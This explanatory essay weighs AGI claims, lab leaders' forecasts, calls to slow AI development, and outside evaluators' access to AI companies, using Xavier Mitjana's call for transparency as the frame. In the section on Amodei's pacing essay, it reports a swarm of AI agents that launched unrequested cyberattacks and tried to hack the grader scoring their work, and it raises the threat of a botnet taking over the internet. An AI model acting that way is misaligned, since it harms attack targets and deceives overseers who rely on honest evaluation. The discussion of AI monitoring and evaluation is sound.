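# Xavier Mitjana on AGI claims, timelines and the pace of AI progress

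## Who is Xavier Mitjana, and which claims about AGI are at issue?

Xavier Mitjana explains artificial intelligence (AI) to Spanish-speaking audiences. RTVE's *Xavier Mitjana, especialista en IA, pide transparencia sobre los modelos*, the written summary of a broadcast on Spain's public radio on 13 September 2026, describes him as a "divulgador", or populariser, and AI specialist. A YouTube channel under his name had about 295,000 subscribers and 328 videos averaging 20 minutes in August 2025, according to the video analytics company vidIQ. He is outside the companies that build AI, and in the broadcast he asked them to be transparent about their models.

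The broadcast came at the end of a week in which the heads of some of those companies had talked openly about slowing AI development. Their statements added to an older argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. People often conflate three claims, that AGI is already here, that it will come by some date, and that development should slow, but someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, says AGI has arrived. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, says it is two or three years away. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for slowing down for reasons that don't depend on whether any current system is AGI.

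### What counts as AGI

There is no agreed test for AGI. *What is artificial general intelligence* (2026), an explainer in the Catalan newspaper Ara, defines it in the usual way, as a system that can match or exceed human abilities "in practically all cognitive tasks". The definition leaves open how many tasks can be missing before "practically all" becomes false, and whether the system must match an average adult or an expert. Each speaker decides these points for himself.

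Hassabis sets about as high a bar for AGI as anyone. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive capacities of the human mind, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 on an interview he gave to The Wall Street Journal that October. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* words the definition less strictly, as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which a system could satisfy while still lacking something that people have. Hassabis wants to see original thought and is unimpressed by high scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that companies use to compare models. He regards those scores as optimisation on narrow tasks, 程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

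In February 2026 he proposed a way to look for it, the "Einstein test". A tester would give an AI all the scientific knowledge humanity had before 1901 and nothing later, then see whether it could work out, without outside hints, what Einstein published in 1905: special relativity, the explanation of the photoelectric effect, the account of Brownian motion (the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid) and the equation E = mc². Nobody can run this test on a model already on the market, because such a model has been trained on thousands of explanations of relativity, and deriving the theory would not show original thought. Someone would have to train a new model on old texts alone, and if that model failed, the cause might be the small amount of old text rather than a limit on AI's capacity for original thought. The test therefore evaluates a method of building AI more than any product a company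 might announce as AGI.

Huang's standard is much looser. When he had to explain on a podcast why he thought AGI had been achieved, he cited viral AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and showy automations, according to Parolari (2026) in *Jensen Huang dice que la Inteligencia Artificial General ya está aquí*. Parolari makes fun of one example, which involved caring for a Tamagotchi, the toy digital pet. That example deserves the mockery, but it is related to a serious idea, that an AI able to take on a job and finish it has crossed the line that matters economically, whatever it may lack as a mind.

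A model that can operate a computer and complete a professional's work without help may well be AGI by a standard of useful work. Those abilities don't show that it meets Hassabis's standard, because a system could have them without ever having an idea like Einstein's. The two men could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

### The claim that AGI is here

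In September 2026 this became a dispute about a real product, GPT-6 Astra, a new model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. After its release, Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, was more careful. According to Reason Why's *La AGI ha llegado*, he suggested that people may later date the start of the AGI era to roughly this moment. The Spanish trade magazine links the renewed debate to a shift towards systems that act on computers and do professional work, abilities that count towards AGI under a looser definition.

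Alcolea (2026) points out in *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra* that Huang had already claimed AGI had arrived before. If it had arrived then, GPT-6 Astra can't be what brought it. Either the earlier announcement was premature or his standard has since changed, and in both cases his latest announcement deserves less weight than it would have had on its own. Alcolea also remarks that Huang has to be an optimist because Nvidia holds the industry together. That is a reason to ask for his evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

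Brockman's version is harder to fault, but it is also less useful because no one can now test a prediction about how people will one day date an era. The phrase "roughly this moment" also allows for the decisive model to be a later one. Brockman is a senior figure at OpenAI and was speaking about his own company's product, yet he stopped short of the unqualified statement that a supplier made.

### The claim that AGI will come by a certain date

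Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 blog post that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. The claim is about method and includes no date for when AGI will be built. A company might know how to build something years before it has the chips or the money to do so.

Amodei mostly avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI". He describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working at machine speed and coordinating flawlessly. This is much more than a single system that equals a person. In an October 2024 essay, he named 2026 as the earliest year for it but allowed that it could take much longer. He returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word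 essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, published on 26 January 2026. There he gave a timeline for a narrower milestone, writing that the current generation of AI might be only one to two years from building the next generation by itself. Counted from the essay, that means some time between early 2027 and early 2028. Unlike the 2024 forecast, which gives only an earliest date, this one also has a latest date. But Amodei says only that the milestone may be that close, so a late arrival would count against the forecast without strictly refuting it.

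Amodei's evidence is mostly the trend. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in four years AI models went from hardly being able to produce one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI firms, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. This is relevant evidence for his own milestone, since building an AI model largely means writing code. It is weaker support for a date by which AI will match people at everything else.

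Hassabis has given the most forecasts and the most precise ones. According to 程, he said for a long time that AGI was at least five to ten years away. He shortened that estimate several times during 2026. The right-hand column below shows each of his forecasts in calendar dates.

| When he spoke | His forecast for AGI | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
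| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, before the margin |
| July 2026 | Three or four years | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The July figure comes from Ara and the other three from 澎湃新闻. Some of the shrinkage is due to the passage of time. If Hassabis had not changed his mind after June, his "three to five years" would have become a little under three to a little under five by October. The near end of his window moved closer by about eight months more than the passage of time explains, and the far end by well over a year and a half. So he did revise his view, mainly by giving up the possibility of a late arrival.

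His reason for the change is less clear. 澎湃新闻 connects it with Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which raised 2.1 billion dollars in May 2026. In a February 2026 technical report, the company claimed that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding to drug-like molecules. AlphaFold 3 is an earlier model for predicting the structures of biological molecules. A gain of that size would be strong evidence that AI can speed up science, and Hassabis wants AGI for science. But treating it as evidence about AGI seems inconsistent with his own standard, because predicting how molecules bind is about as narrow as the benchmark tasks he dismisses.

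Reports differ on Hassabis's current job. Reports in July called him chief executive of Google DeepMind, and 澎湃新闻 still did on 22 October. Three days later 程 gave his title as chairman, and a November report in The News International names Koray Kavukcuoglu as the lab's chief. Hassabis most likely handed over the running of the lab in the autumn. He was therefore still leading it when he made his forecasts from April to July, but may not have been when he made the October one.

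### The claim that development should slow

Mitjana was responding to statements of this last sort. In early September 2026, an Anthropic employee resigned and issued a dire warning about AI's capabilities, after which public fear of catastrophe grew (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, Axios, 2026). On 11 September, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down if other leading labs did too (relayed in *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, Slashdot, 2026).

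The next day Fortune released an interview in which Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He said there was too much safety work to do, and he was happy to be able to do it as a private company. He called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Asked whether the risk really was 10%, he replied that he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, so his answers offer no way to tell whether the actual risk is above or below the level he called unacceptable.

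Amodei published the fullest case that same Saturday. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, though they need not stop training models and progress "will still seem fast". His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because it is increasingly able to help build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of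 hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He also responds to the objection that people have been calling for a pause since 2023. He thinks extra time would have helped little then, because the models were too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, and one or two more years of study could greatly reduce the danger.

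The argument rests largely on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, which no experiment will settle. It also depends on facts, chiefly how fast progress has become inside the companies, and on the assumption that the time gained would make a difference. Amodei (2026) addresses that assumption in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster and says that the size of the risk depends on what AI's builders and their societies choose to do. None of these premises is about AGI, so someone who thinks AGI is decades away could still accept the argument if they believed that swarms of agents would soon be much more capable.

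In July, Hassabis called for "urgent action" in what he described as a "precious window before AGI arrives", as TechRadar reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. He wanted an international body of technical experts to evaluate the most powerful models before launch, at first voluntarily and later as a requirement. In October he told The Wall Street Journal that laws written before people understand the technology will almost certainly be bad, and that bad regulation is worse than none. The two positions are compatible if the voluntary stage lasts long enough for people to learn what to regulate, but a forecast of two to three years leaves little time for that.

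Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but Dave Karpf, who often dissects manifestos by technology executives, did not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing its own share sale. A leading company has an interest in rules that hold everyone to the same speed. Amodei comes close to granting this when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei's warning about the agents could still be correct despite this interest.

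## What has Mitjana said about AGI and the speed of AI?

Mitjana spoke on *14 horas fin de semana*, a weekend programme on Radio Nacional de España (RNE), the day after Amodei published his essay and Fortune released its interview with Altman. RTVE quotes him directly only once. He said that AI is evolving "muy muy rápido" (very, very fast) and that it "potencialmente puede entrañar riesgos" (could potentially carry risks). The rest is paraphrase. Put together, his argument runs roughly as follows:

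1. AI is developing very fast.
2. It may carry risks.
3. If the companies don't show what they have, everyone else can only trust their opinion.
4. So the companies should be transparent about their models.

The conclusion needs two more premises, which he presumably takes for granted. One is that the companies don't already show enough, which has to be added because the third step is only a conditional. The other is that trusting their opinion isn't good enough. The first two steps support this premise, since few people would mind taking a company's word about a slow, harmless technology.

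Mitjana therefore accepts a good part of what the lab leaders say. He doesn't have to rely on them for this, because anyone who has used a few successive models can see that they have improved quickly. But outsiders can't see whether Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has sped up progress since the summer, because that work happens inside the companies. Mitjana's argument gives a reason to suspend judgement on that claim, but not to think it false. Unlike Karpf's criticism, which depends partly on the leaders' motives, the argument would apply even to an executive with nothing to gain from a slowdown, who could still misjudge his own company's models, and outsiders would be no better placed to notice.

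The argument is much weaker against the claim that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has released that model, so people can try it, and much of the remaining disagreement is about what "AGI" means, which more disclosure wouldn't settle. The argument applies partly to forecasts. Anyone can examine the public record of past models, but a lab leader may also be relying on an unreleased model, and outsiders can't tell how much the forecast depends on it. RTVE does not report Mitjana himself applying his reasoning to either case.

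It is also unclear how much transparency he wants. "What they have" could mean the unreleased models, the results of the companies' own tests, or both. Transparency about the models could in turn mean publishing them for anyone to download or letting a few outside evaluators examine them. The difference matters because of his second step. If a model is dangerous, publishing it could spread the danger, while limited outside evaluation would carry far less risk.

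RTVE's summary of what Mitjana said mentions neither AGI nor a date for it, although AGI was in the news that weekend. *T01E22* (Zapata, 2026), a blog post from the day of the broadcast, reports that Altman had said eight days earlier that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI. The post treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, so it is weak evidence of Altman's exact words.

It is also unclear from the summary whether he favours a slowdown, although he was responding to the leaders' calls for one. He might want the companies to show their evidence before the public decides, or he might equally support slowing down now and want transparency as part of it, much as Amodei's own plan begins with access for outside evaluators. When he remarks that people can only trust the companies' opinion, he describes a predicament without advising anyone whether to trust them.

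One broadcast is too little evidence to attribute to Mitjana a definition of AGI, a timeline or a change of tone since 2023. If he has given a definition or a date, it is most likely to be in his videos. The figures in vidIQ's *Xavier Mitjana* (2025) imply that he had published about 109 hours of them by August 2025. His channel was then four years old, so it already existed when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the channel's daily views rose from about 8,000 on 6 August to about 45,600 on 9 August, the highest in a thirty-day period. The timing may be a coincidence, and viewing figures can't show whether he endorsed, questioned or simply repeated OpenAI's claims about the model.

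## Is he right that outsiders must take the companies' word?

Mitjana's complaint is weakest for claims about a released model such as GPT-6 Astra and strongest for claims about work inside the companies. Nobody can check forecasts of AGI until the date has passed, not even the people who make them.

### What a released model can do

The ARC Prize Foundation designs benchmarks to measure how far AI is from AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every frontier model the foundation tried when it launched the benchmark scored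 below 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference is the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra plays through a long series of separate requests. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, it carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense the record when it grows long. The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons.

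| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra does about equally well at every effort setting when its reasoning is preserved, but its score depends heavily on effort when it has only its notes. So its problem in the standard harness was probably that it lost part of what it had worked out about a game. As further evidence, on games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used about half as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) with OpenAI's tools, presumably because it didn't have to redo its earlier thinking.

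ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Astra falls well short of that standard. But human players keep their memory between moves, so the higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people. With OpenAI's tools and at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for puzzle skill.

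OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening lines of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Someone who read only those lines would have seen just the more flattering figure, but anyone could look up ARC Prize's results and find both figures, with the conditions and costs, so Mitjana's complaint fails on this point. However, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's tools preserve, so it can confirm that Astra wins but has a less complete view of how it does so.

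None of this makes Astra AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim it does. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that there is no agreed test, that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a threshold, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It also quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there", which is much less guarded than his remark about how people may one day date the AGI era.

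Some proposed tests do have a pass mark. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and suggested that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Outsiders could run a test like that on Astra without OpenAI's help, though they would still have to agree that it was the right test.

Checking released models may also become harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a study of public models in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research and development (R&D) are getting harder to measure. One reason is that once a model scores 99.9% on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark can't show whether the model's successor is better.

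### What happens inside the companies

Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society points out, the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and OpenAI used Astra afterwards to formalise and verify it. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, but they can't tell from the proof how many attempts the model needed or how much people helped.

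Claims about the speed of research rarely come with evidence as solid as a proof. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. A month later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google reached this finding because the lab's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

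The two companies seem to disagree because they measured different things. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work, and Google estimated the rate of progress. If Anthropic's 26% is a share of working time, Claude now does its part instantly, and everything else goes at the old speed, the work as a whole would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, since people also use Claude on work they lead themselves, or smaller, since Claude's part takes some time and needs checking. AI can therefore do a large share of the work while speeding it up only modestly. If Anthropic's models overrate Claude's work, outsiders have no way to correct for it.

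Google's position has also become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Perhaps things changed within weeks, or perhaps AI contributes a lot while progress gets harder to make, so the overall rate stays the same. Outsiders can't tell without the internal data.

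Anthropic's August risk report is the best evidence for Mitjana's complaint. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports both versions, along with METR's calculation that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording wasn't false, but it was firmer than what the company believed. When Mitjana spoke in September, the public had no way to find this out.

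METR has since provided a second opinion. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

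The estimates vary widely. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gives a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger than it was.

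Still, the result supports much of what Amodei wrote in September, since AI does seem to be speeding up AI research at his company. But METR's comparison starts in October 2025, so it doesn't show that the change came "since roughly the summer". METR also thinks factors other than AI played a large role at first.

The assessment also shows why sincere reports from staff are a poor substitute for measurement. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they were right, the company could still be only twice as fast, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may then wait for a long training run. Outsiders had raised similar doubts before Mitjana spoke. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the report's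 staff survey was weak evidence because of its size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks for the basic facts about such a survey, including what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

### Forecasts

Nobody can verify Hassabis's forecast of two to three years by inspecting Google's models, because even complete access wouldn't show how fast future ones will improve. The track record of earlier forecasts is more informative. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with what several groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company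 leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

Some forecasts were far too slow. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like Navier–Stokes was about 2054. Todd's forecasts were also too slow. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

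The record is short, and all the forecasts cover the same period of rapid AI progress, so they are much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Most of the targets, such as benchmark results and revenue figures, were also easier to score than AGI. People could still disagree about whether AGI has arrived when Hassabis's date comes. But if the leaders' past error is any guide, his forecast needs only a moderate correction. Multiplying "two to three years" by one to three gives two to nine years, or roughly late 2028 to late 2035.

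Distrust of lab leaders doesn't by itself justify longer timelines. Someone who thinks Hassabis is unreliable has a reason to ignore his forecast and return to whatever they would have believed without it. To conclude that AGI is further off, they need other evidence, and groups with less commercial interest in AGI have recently underestimated the pace of progress. METR's work at Anthropic also moved many people towards shorter timelines, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement).

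### Access for evaluators and reasons for secrecy

Outsiders have gained more access to the companies since the broadcast, although METR had started its assessment a month earlier and Amodei had promised further access the day before the broadcast. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

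Such access can lead to public disagreement with a company. After reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it also found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

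Readers of METR's work must still take a good deal on trust. METR did not try the unreleased models itself for its study of the speed-up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers now have an independent evaluator's word as well as the company's, which is a real improvement but falls short of seeing the evidence themselves.

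Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them because the details had commercial value and because competitors could use them to speed up their own research. The second reason is serious for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, since publishing ways to do research faster would have the opposite effect. It is also convenient for a company with competitors, and readers can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

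The case for secrecy is much clearer in cryptography. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and their statement named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Publishing everything could have helped attackers exploit the weaknesses. But the public did not have to rely on the companies alone, because a government agency with the right expertise can check a dangerous claim in private and tell everyone else whether it is true. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.
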